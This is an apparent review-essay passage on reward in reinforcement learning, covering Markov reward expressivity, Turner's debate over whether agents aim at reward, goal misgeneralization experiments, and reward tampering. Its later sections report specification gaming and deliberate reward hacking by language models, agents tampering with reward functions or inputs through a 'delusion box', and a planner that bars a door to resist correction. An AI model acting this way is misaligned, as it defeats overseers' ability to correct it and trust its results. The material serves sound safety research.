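In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove the corresponding result for the task of choosing a different action in each of the two states. Changing the discount factor doesn't make this task expressible, and neither does letting the actions affect movement between the states. The paper considers a designer who has a task in mind and a learner who receives only rewards. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions. Each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward captures. Another example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, when any of the four directions will do.

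Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding a suitable reward function or showing that none exists. As in the example above, a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where each weight is the discounted number of times the policy takes a particular action in a particular state. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, and a standard linear program can check whether any set of rewards satisfies all the inequalities.

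They used the method on random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. At nearly every setting, some of the tasks were inexpressible, and the inexpressible share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the two-state task is not an isolated case. But we can't infer much from these results about how many of people's actual goals are inexpressible, since nobody picks goals at random from a list of policies.

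Another theorem fits the broken bulb example: a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function expresses it in both. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will be in.

### What memory repairs, and what it costs

The designer can fix the two-room task by making the colour the robot showed in the previous room part of the state. The reward is then 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. RR and GG each earn 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a total of 9, while RG and GR earn 0.

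This raises the number of states from two to five, one for the start and one for each combination of room and remembered colour. Remembering the last ten colours would multiply the number of states by up to 1,024, and the robot might have to learn a separate value for each. Abel and colleagues concentrate on Markov rewards partly because of this growth.

The robot also needs access to the memory, or its reward would depend on something it couldn't observe. The designer has to know in advance which fact is worth remembering. A reward of 1 for a match is meaningless without a record of the last colour, so the goal is now partly in the reward function and partly in the state.

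Other repairs no longer require the agent to maximise a simple sum of rewards. Suppose red earns 1/e in the east and −1/w in the west, and green earns nothing. RR and GG then total 0, RG totals 1 and GR totals −1. The designer could express the goal without memory if allowed to ask for a total as close to 0 as possible instead of the largest total. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a similar case of four policies that Markov rewards can't put in the desired order. A non-linear function of the total can order them, and so can linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what "always" or "eventually" happens. But when no outcome depends on chance, temporal logic can only sort policies into two classes, so it can't rank three of them.

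*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a designer can also express more goals by using several reward functions at once. In the two-room task, the designer could require both the reward just described and its negative to total at least 0.

### Five conditions on preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, it always produces a lottery over histories that is at least as good as the other's.

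In the table below, A, B and C are lotteries. A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means they are equally good. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. t·A is A with the step t added to the start of every history.

| Condition | In plain words | Formally |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two prospects can be compared | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't go in circles | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
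| Independence | Mixing the same alternative into both options doesn't change which is better | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for 0 < p < 1 |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the one in between | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two futures scales the preference between them by that step's discount | q(t·A) + (1 − q)B ~ q(t·B) + (1 − q)A, where q = 1/(1 + γ(t)) |

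The theorem is that a Markov reward with a discount γ(t) can express the preferences if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions. The discount is between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that the first four are equivalent to the existence of a *utility function* u, which gives each history a number so that better lotteries have higher average utility. The change in utility at each step is already a kind of reward, but it may depend on the entire history.

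The fifth condition removes the dependence. In terms of utility, it becomes

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and call the utility of the single step t its reward, r(t). The equation reduces to

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

A history is therefore worth the reward for its first step plus the discounted worth of the rest. Applying this to each step in turn gives the return.

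The fifth condition implies that a shared first step can weaken or cancel a preference but never reverse it. The two-room task violates this condition because red is better than green in the west after a red light in the east, but worse after a green light.

Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to a designer who observes more than the agent does. The five conditions then apply to the designer's preferences, and the designer's observations can include the extra memory.

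### Which conditions could a reasonable agent reject?

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) use these conditions to criticise how the field treats the reward hypothesis. Their other two "dogmas" are the focus on environments at the expense of agents, and the habit of treating learning as a search that stops once it finds a solution. They want to drop those two, but they concede that the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, and ask only that designers notice what they give up when they write down a reward.

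The main objection is to completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and the same may be true of a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equally good. If the walk and the breakfast were equally good, making the breakfast slightly better would decide the choice, but if they are incomparable, it might not. A defender can reply that an agent has to do something, and that some complete ranking will fit whatever it does. That is true, but the ranking will then include comparisons the designer never made.

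Continuity rules out absolute priorities. For example, a designer might hold that a self-driving taxi should never accept any extra chance of a crash to save time, but continuity requires that some chance be small enough to be worth the time saved. Continuity seems more reasonable than the designer's rule here, because a taxi that followed the rule would stay parked if driving were any riskier than not driving.

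Independence is harder to defend. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Within each choice, both options share an 89% chance of the same result: $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence requires people to ignore the shared part, so they can't hold both preferences. This is the Allais paradox, which *Three Dogmas* cites as evidence that rewards can't express some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues answer evidence of human irrationality by separating people's goals from their behaviour. That accounts for mistakes, but not for somebody who understands the paradox and still holds both preferences.

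Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, give a biological case against independence. They consider the goal of gathering food while keeping risk within a budget. For example, foraging might bring 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, staying home might bring neither, and the budget might be an average risk of 1%. The best plan is to forage half the time. Under any summed reward, the value of foraging with probability p is

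p·V(forage) + (1 − p)·V(stay)

If an agent forages with probability p, its expected reward is a straight line in p, so it is highest at one end or the same everywhere. No reward can therefore make foraging half the time better than both always foraging and never foraging.

The mathematics is correct, but a cap on average risk seems to describe a regulator's rule better than an animal's needs. An animal dies when its body temperature or blood sugar actually crosses a limit, and a reward function can express that by giving no reward after death. Hamidi and Deacon also argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms in different niches that nobody can rank. But an individual grasshopper could have complete preferences even if nobody can rank the organisms that evolution produces. They say they are not contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms.

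### Is reward enough for intelligence?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different hypothesis, although Sutton is a co-author: that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. In one example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried, and social intelligence to bluff rivals who might steal them. Silver and colleagues think maximising reward explains why each ability exists, whereas a separate goal for each ability would only describe what it does.

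The two-room task doesn't refute this claim, which requires only that some rewards require many abilities in rich enough environments. *Reward is enough* also holds that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk aversion, which *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes. Weighted combinations are easy to represent, since a weighted sum of rewards is another reward. Risk aversion is harder to represent. If each meal is worth less than the one before, the reward for a meal depends on how many the agent has already eaten, so the state has to include that count.

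TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence, and only repeat that known solutions are consistent with reward maximisation. This is a fair criticism of the squirrel example, because one can describe almost any useful ability as serving some reward. The Go program AlphaGo is better evidence. Earlier programs treated shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems, while AlphaGo became stronger at all of them by maximising wins. But its first version also learned from records of human games, so reward was not its only source of skill.

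### Fitting a reward and having a goal

Even if a reward exists that would produce a system's behaviour, the system may not have the corresponding goal. Any fixed policy is optimal under a reward function that gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for any other. This is true even of a robot that follows a table of random digits, but nobody would say that the robot wants to follow the table.

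Bowling and colleagues see a problem with defining goals as sets of acceptable policies, because achieving such a goal would take no intelligence beyond carrying out a listed policy. They therefore define goals by outcomes, without reference to any particular environment, and leave the agent to work out how to achieve them.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward doesn't change the preferences they express. They also argue that a goal, unlike a habit, combines with new knowledge. If an experimenter moves the water in a maze and a rat stops going to the old place, psychologists take that as evidence that the rat's behaviour was directed at the water. The five-cell Q-learning robot would fail this test, because it can learn that the reward has moved only by driving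 there.

Sutton's standard for having a goal is looser. According to Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a goal when seeing it as having one helps an observer understand its behaviour. A thermostat might meet this standard, but the robot with the table of random digits would not, because the reward function that fits it is a copy of the table and wouldn't help an observer predict anything more.

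An observer would need something like the broken bulb to find out whether a robot that has always shown red is pursuing red lights, matching lights or neither.

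## Does a trained agent aim at its reward?

A trained agent does not necessarily aim at its reward. Reward changes an agent during training, but it may end up pursuing something else that coincided with the reward. How likely this is depends on the agent's design and on the situations it met in training. An agent that plans by searching for high predicted reward does aim at reward, or at least at its own prediction of it. Other agents never receive the reward as an input, and it is less clear what aiming at reward would mean for them.

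### One step of learning

The five-cell robot learned values and then chose the action with the highest value. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action. The simplest rule, called REINFORCE, is

θ ← θ + α r ∇ log π(a)

where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, α is the learning rate, r is the reward, and π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The term ∇ log π(a) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely.

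Suppose a robot can go left or right and has one parameter for each, both starting at 0. It goes right with probability

π(right) = e^θ_R / (e^θ_L + e^θ_R)

which is 0.5 at the start. At even odds, the gradient is 0.5 for the parameter of the chosen action and −0.5 for the other. The robot goes right and gets a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is

θ_R = 0 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05
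θ_L = 0 + 0.1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.05

and the probability of going right rises from 0.5 to about 0.525. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 0.55, a reward of 0 would have left it alone, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.475.

In longer tasks, the multiplier is usually the return that followed the action minus the return the agent expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method, also limits how far one update can change the policy.

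In all these versions, the reward affects the size and sign of the update, but the policy does not have to receive it as an input. If somebody deleted the reward function after training, this robot would behave as before.

There is still a precise sense in which the algorithm maximises reward. If r(a) is the reward for action a, the average update, leaving out the learning rate, is

Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ log π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) r(a)

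because ∇ log π(a) equals ∇π(a)/π(a). The right-hand side is the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. So on average the learning algorithm moves the policy towards higher expected reward. This describes how one policy replaces another during training, and leaves open what any of those policies computes when it chooses an action.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that trained agents probably won't care mainly about reward, basing this on the role reward plays in learning. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Because the definition concerns choices, such an agent need not represent reward explicitly.

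In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is probably processing the rubbish and the bin, so the resulting updates strengthen its tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and throw it away. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, since its training has not strengthened decisions made for the sake of the button. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press the button more, and less rubbish would reach the bin.

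In reply to the objection that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, agents selected for getting reward are also selected for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly want other things.

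Some textbook theorems guarantee that an algorithm will converge on the policy with the highest return. Turner thinks they tell us little about real agents, though they seem to count against his view. Q-learning, for example, has such a guarantee only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Turner imagines a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An agent that met the theorems' conditions would end up travelling there to take it, but a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

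The weakest step in the argument is the inference from the update to the robot's motives. Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but in November 2022 he withdrew this claim as untrue in general. The gradient update makes the action more likely, but it may do so by changing parts of the network that had no role in choosing it. In a simple network that scores each action by a weighted sum of features, the update changes the weight of every feature that was active at the time. If the button is in view whenever the robot throws rubbish away, the update ties that action to the sight of the button as well as to the rubbish. So we can't infer what the robot will care about just from what seems relevant to the task.

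### Would a reward seeker score higher?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Turner's essay. He expects that if a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing actions because they should lead to reward will tend to work better than trying to complete the task, so training should select for reward-seeking over time.

The strength of this objection depends on how often reward and task differ. Suppose that on one task in twenty, the reward function gives 1 to work that only looks finished and 0 to work that is finished. A policy that always completes the task earns an average reward of 0.95, while one that does whatever it correctly predicts will be rewarded earns 1. Training can favor the second policy because of that 0.05 difference. If the reward function made no mistakes, both policies would earn 1, and training could not favor either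 on this basis.

Steven Byrnes pointed out in the same discussion that reward and task completion may coincide in the first examples an agent meets, so the agent might come to want either or both. If it comes to want task completion and understands its own training, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden replied that this is less plausible if the reward always differs slightly from any other target. For example, an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes agreed, all else being equal, but noted that other parts of training, such as penalties on the network's parameters, can favour a policy with a slightly lower score.

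Christiano seems right that errors in the reward create pressure towards modelling the reward, and people who train agents on difficult tasks should expect such errors. But the pressure has an effect only if the agent encounters the errors in training and its network can represent what will be rewarded. Even then, training may produce an agent that still aims at the task and has learned a list of exceptions.

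### What Turner changed in 2025

Turner returned to the question after people asked him whether the behaviour of recent language models had proved him wrong. LessWrong's *Reward Functions*, an index of posts on the forum where he published both pieces, dates his reassessment to 19 December 2025. These models often engage in *specification gaming*, which means earning reward by a route the designer didn't intend, without altering how the reward is computed. A model might, for instance, write down the expected answers to a set of software tests instead of writing a program that works. Turner replied that this differs from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, and separated three ideas that he had rejected in 2022:

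- Reward is, by definition, what a trained agent optimises.
- Reward functions represent goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning will mainly optimise their reward signal.

He still rejects the first two. The policy-gradient update supports his rejection of the first, since a policy can improve without using the reward as an input. The disagreement over the second is partly about words. Work on the reward hypothesis shows that a reward function can record a designer's preferences. A search can also choose a reward function for its effects on a limited learner, as in the Boxes experiment.

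On the third, Turner thinks the evidence so far supports him, including an experiment in which a model rarely edited its own reward. But he considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before the agent knew what reward was. He no longer endorses that argument, because language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already considers what will earn reward, training can strengthen the habit. He also suspects that models learn a stereotype of clever AIs as reward seekers and may act it out. And he suspects it would be easy to make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

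Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he has stated what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible result about a trained system that meets these conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between more reward without the completed task and the completed task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
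- Its behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on demonstrations of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

A stricter version also requires evidence that the system didn't learn the behaviour from text about misbehaving AI. That evidence might come from repeating the result with a model trained on no text about AI.

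The third condition makes the test narrower than Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer. A system might always choose the option it expects to score higher, at the expense of the task, but never interfere with the scoring. It would meet the 2022 definition but fail the 2025 test. The threshold also excludes a system that chooses reward 60% of the time, though its developers would have good reason to worry about it. So if no system passes the test, that will be evidence against only the strongest form of reward-seeking.

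### Designs that search for reward

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which learn without a model of what each action leads to. A planner, such as the robot with a map and a readable reward function, instead compares predicted rewards before each move.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, also searches for reward. At each position in its search, it examines the move with the highest value of

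Q(s, a) + U(s, a)

where Q is the average predicted result of the positions examined so far after move a, and U is a bonus for moves it has examined less. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. AlphaZero therefore aims at predicted reward every time it plays. But it searches only through moves on the board, so it can't consider raising its score without winning. It never faces the choice in Turner's definition.

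A planner that learns to predict reward can face that choice. In training, the five-cell robot could learn a model that predicts a reward of 1 in cell 5, or one that predicts a 1 on the reward wire. The two models make the same predictions as long as the wire works. A robot with the second model would value a way of putting a 1 on the wire without driving anywhere.

A policy-gradient algorithm can also train a network that keeps track of reward by itself. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, another does so with probability 0.2, and these probabilities occasionally swap. A network with no memory may learn to always press the left lever. If the probabilities swap after training has stopped, it will keep pressing left.

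Now suppose the network has a memory, receives its latest action and reward as inputs, and trains through many swaps. After a run of successes, the odds that the left lever is still the good one might be 49 to 1. A reward of 0 is four times as likely from the bad lever as from the good one, so each failure divides the odds by 4, and three failures in a row reduce them to about 0.77 to 1. The right lever is then the better choice, and a well-trained network will switch to it even though its parameters no longer change. The outer algorithm is still model-free, but it has produced a policy that responds to reward at once. Critics of Turner's essay therefore say that restricting its argument to model-free algorithms doesn't save it.

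The example shows that policy-gradient training can produce a network that uses reward, but it is weaker evidence that the network plans for reward. A network following the rule "switch after three failures in a row" would behave much the same without predicting anything.

| Design | What reward does when the agent acts | Does the agent aim at reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network with no reward input | Nothing | Not by design, since it follows whatever habits training strengthened |
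| Network with a memory that receives past rewards | It is one of the inputs | It can learn to, if what earns reward changes during training |
| Planner with a model of reward | The planner searches for high predicted reward | Yes, as its model defines reward |
| AlphaZero | The program searches for a predicted win | Yes, within the game |
| Network that proposes several answers, with a reward model that picks one | The reward model scores each answer | The selection does, but the network that proposes the answers need not |

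Turner's argument is strongest for networks that receive no reward, while his critics are right about planners. Either argument could apply to a large network trained by policy gradients, because its designers don't know which procedure it has learned.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The best-known experiments on what trained agents pursue used small agents in simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train networks to play from the screen image, generally on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. In CoinRun, the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still ran and jumped skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin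 and went to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one its reward function specified. It differs from specification gaming because the reward function was correct throughout and the agent earns little reward in the new situation.

The coin had some influence on the agents, which missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

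Other games produced different mistakes:

- A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the position of the cheese within a small region helped, but the mouse relied on the corner until the region was quite large.
- A mouse trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way.
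- An agent received reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, although it needed only half of them.

To test whether the CoinRun agent's goal was to go right or to reach the wall at the end, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going in all 114 cases where it got that far. Yet its value network (the "critic"), which estimated future reward during training but didn't compute the reward itself, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The agent had thus learned two different substitutes for the coin, one in its policy and one in its value estimates.

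Langosco and colleagues tested a way to distinguish an agent that has learned the wrong goal from one that has lost its ability. Their measure estimates the probability that a path through a 20-by-20 grid came from an agent heading for some square, rather than from a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. The probability was 0.9999 for a path to the wrong square and 0.0674 for a path that wandered after the starting point changed. But the researchers had constructed these paths to imitate the two kinds of failure, so the result shows only that the measure can tell them apart. They say it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

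None of these agents received its reward as an input, so none could detect that reaching the end of the level no longer produced reward. An agent that aimed only at reward, and still expected to find it at the right-hand end, would also have run past the coin. The experiments show that training on a correct reward function doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal, but they don't test whether an agent that understood its reward signal would pursue it.

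### How much variety does training need?

Later experiments tested how much variety in training prevents the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough. The agent then also collected coins in other parts of the level, where it had never seen one in training.

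Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training may not rule out a substitute goal if it rarely conflicts with the true one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour. A policy that always pursues the substitute loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best and α is no greater than ε, it can accept this one. For example, with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, an agent that always heads for the corner can pass as well trained. The theorem shows that this is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens.

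Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and its own. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so training concentrates on those. A policy whose worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable can't lose more than ε on any mixture of levels.

Ordinary training led to the wrong goal in two of three simulated mazes until about 10% of levels distinguished that goal from the intended one. In the third maze, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods worked at 1% in the maze with cheese in the corner. The best one worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%, but it used a program that calculated the best possible score for each level. When the same method had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training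 in the maze with keys and chests.

This is a promising result for small mazes, but it depends on designers creating levels that separate the goals and having a reward function that is correct in those levels. That may be hard when they don't know which substitute the agent has learned.

### Three motives for one robot

*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) defines goal misgeneralisation in terms that apply to the five-cell robot. The agent behaves as a maximiser of a substitute reward in both training and test environments, but its behaviour matches that of a true-reward maximiser only in training.

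When the reward is at the charger, a robot that wants to reach the charger, one that wants to go right, and one that wants to maximise the signal will all drive right. They visit the same cells and receive the same rewards, so no amount of training in this row can favour one motive on the ground that it earns more. Two changes would separate them:

| Motive | Training | Charger and lamp swap places, and the reward moves with the charger | Only the reward moves to the lamp, and the robot has the new reward function |
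|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the charger | Right | Left | Right |
| Go right | Right | Right | Right |
| Maximise the signal | Right | Left | Left |

The designer has to switch off learning during these tests, or the tests will train the robot. The robot also has to see where the charger is, and in the last test it has to understand that the reward has moved. If it still drives to the charger in that test, it may not be aiming at the reward signal, or it may not have understood that the reward moved.

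The original robot perceives only its cell number, so it would drive right in both tests. It cannot represent the charger or the signal separately from the cell, and "go right" describes its policy as well as anything can. It makes sense to ask whether an agent wants reward for its own sake only if the agent can represent reward separately from the things that usually earn it.

Turner doubts that a language model's statements about its motive are enough to establish what its motive is. A model that writes "to get higher reward" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase from its training data, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

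### Which motive does training select?

If several motives earn the same reward, something other than the reward must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer goals that depend on simple features, or that give more frequent feedback than the intended goal. The yellow gem fits the first expectation if colour is easier for the network to detect than shape. The keys fit the second because the agent has to find a key before it can open each chest. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't compare networks with different preferences for simple features or frequent feedback.

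Recent work on language models suggests that a tendency to exploit tasks need not come from a faulty reward. Kei Nishimura-Gasparian (2025), in *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, reports that recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and then deliberately act against their instructions to get a high score. Ariana Azarbal (2026), in *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, warns against inferring that a badly written reward function taught them to do so. Training on documents about reward hacking can produce the same behaviour, and she speculates that training a model to be eager to satisfy its users might too, even if none of its training tasks could be exploited.

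The network's starting point may also matter. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to get models to learn exploits through reinforcement learning, and suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry the habit of using exploits from one problem to another. When they trained models on examples instead, the GPT-OSS family carried the habit over much more readily. This evidence is early and concerns a habit rather than a motive. But if the difference also appears under reinforcement learning, two networks trained on the same tasks with the same reward function could come to pursue different things.

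## What happens when the agent can affect how its reward is computed?

An agent that plans to maximize its reward signal has a reason to interfere with whatever produces the signal, while an agent that judges possible futures by its present reward function usually doesn't. This difference is not visible in the formal model, where the reward function is outside the agent's control, but in a physical machine the agent may be able to affect it.

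### Tampering and gaming

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) mention a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. Its designers want it to explore, but it soon learns to drive in circles. This is specification gaming, because the program that computes the reward still works as written.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives an example of reward tampering in which an agent playing a board game interferes with the sensor that counts the score. Designers can respond to the circling robot by writing a better rule, but that doesn't help if the agent can change what the rule measures or replace the rule.

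*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering into two kinds. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, or the human feedback used to train that program. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, so a capable agent could in principle set its own score. In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the program alone but gives it false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, then stops driving.

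The line between tampering and gaming is not perfectly sharp, since Everitt and colleagues also describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming. Where the line falls also depends on what the designers expected. A robot's designers expect it to change what its camera sends to the reward function by turning its head, but not by taping a picture over the lens.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked what very capable agents would do if they could control their own inputs. They imagined a *delusion box* between the agent and the world. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also writes a program d for the box. The box applies this program to the world's observation oᵉ, and the agent receives the result:

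o = d(oᵉ)

At first, the program leaves every observation unchanged. The agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers every computable world consistent with its experience. No real computer could run them. They differ mainly in what they try to maximise:

- The *reinforcement-learning agent* maximises reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 in its observations. It programs the box to replace that number with 1.
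- The *goal-seeking agent* gets credit once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and the credit halves with each step of delay. It programs the box to produce those observations.
- The *prediction-seeking agent* gets credit for correctly predicting its next observation. It programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
- The *knowledge-seeking agent* wants observations that rule out as many possible worlds as they can. The box's output can't teach it anything about the world behind the box, so the ideal version won't use the box consistently.

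An agent may start using the box before it is certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that there is a box, and let r̄ be the average reward the agent could earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

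If r̄ is 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is two-thirds sure. The goal-seeking agent may need far less evidence. For example, if reaching the goal would take ten steps and faking the observations would take three, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. So replacing the reward with a goal doesn't solve the problem if the agent's observations determine whether it has reached the goal.

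Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agent's code. The reinforcement-learning agent can receive a reward of 1 forever, as long as nothing alters the code that operates the box. In a simplified case, Ring and Orseau argue that its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. It can also watch for danger while using the box, because it needs to fake only the reward and can let the rest of each observation through. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can't see threats while using the box and might look for a safe place before switching it on.

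Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for general artificial intelligence, because it behaves as its designers expect. But they don't show that such an agent would be useful or safe. It has no reason to charge a battery or help anyone unless it learns something by doing so. They also assume that every possible world is deterministic, so their argument doesn't cover random noise, such as static on a television.

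### Two planners with ten steps

The reinforcement-learning agent evaluates futures by adding up the reward signals it expects to receive, so it uses the delusion box. In 2007, while designing machines that could rewrite any part of their own code, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a machine should instead use its current reward function to evaluate the futures it simulates. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization* (RF is short for "reward function").

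Suppose a robot has ten steps left. Each step of work earns a reward of 1. The robot can also spend one step replacing its reward function with one that always returns 100. The table compares a planner that adds up predicted signals with one that applies its present reward function to predicted events:

| Plan | Total of predicted signals | Total by the present reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Work for ten steps | 10 | 10 |
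| Tamper, then work for nine steps | 900 | 9 |
| Tamper, then do nothing | 900 | 0 |

The planner that adds up signals tampers, and afterwards has no reason to work. The planner that uses its present reward function works for all ten steps. Both planners predict correctly that the signal would read 100 after tampering, but only one of them counts this in favour of tampering. If θₜ is the reward function in force at step t and θ₀ is the present one, the two planners maximise

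Σ R(sₜ; θₜ) and Σ R(sₜ; θ₀)

where sₜ is the predicted state of the world.

A robot that uses its present reward function to judge future outcomes may also resist correction. Suppose an operator will come in after step five and switch the robot to a different task, which earns nothing under the present function. The robot can spend its first step barring the door. If it takes the switch into account, it expects a total of 5 with the door open and 9 with the door barred, so it bars the door. Everitt and colleagues describe another way to plan, in which the robot chooses each action as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions. It then expects 10 with the door open and 9 with the door barred, so it leaves the door open.

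Everitt and colleagues illustrate these designs with a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects it, and stepping on certain tiles lets the agent change it. The best policy for each design is as follows:

- A standard agent, which maximises predicted signals, changes the function so that it rewards both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.
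- An agent that uses its present function and anticipates changes avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its present function and ignores future changes neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function also has no reason to protect that function from accidents or intruders. The choice of learning rule may affect whether the agent ignores these changes. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of Sarsa naturally anticipate them, while Q-learning may ignore them.

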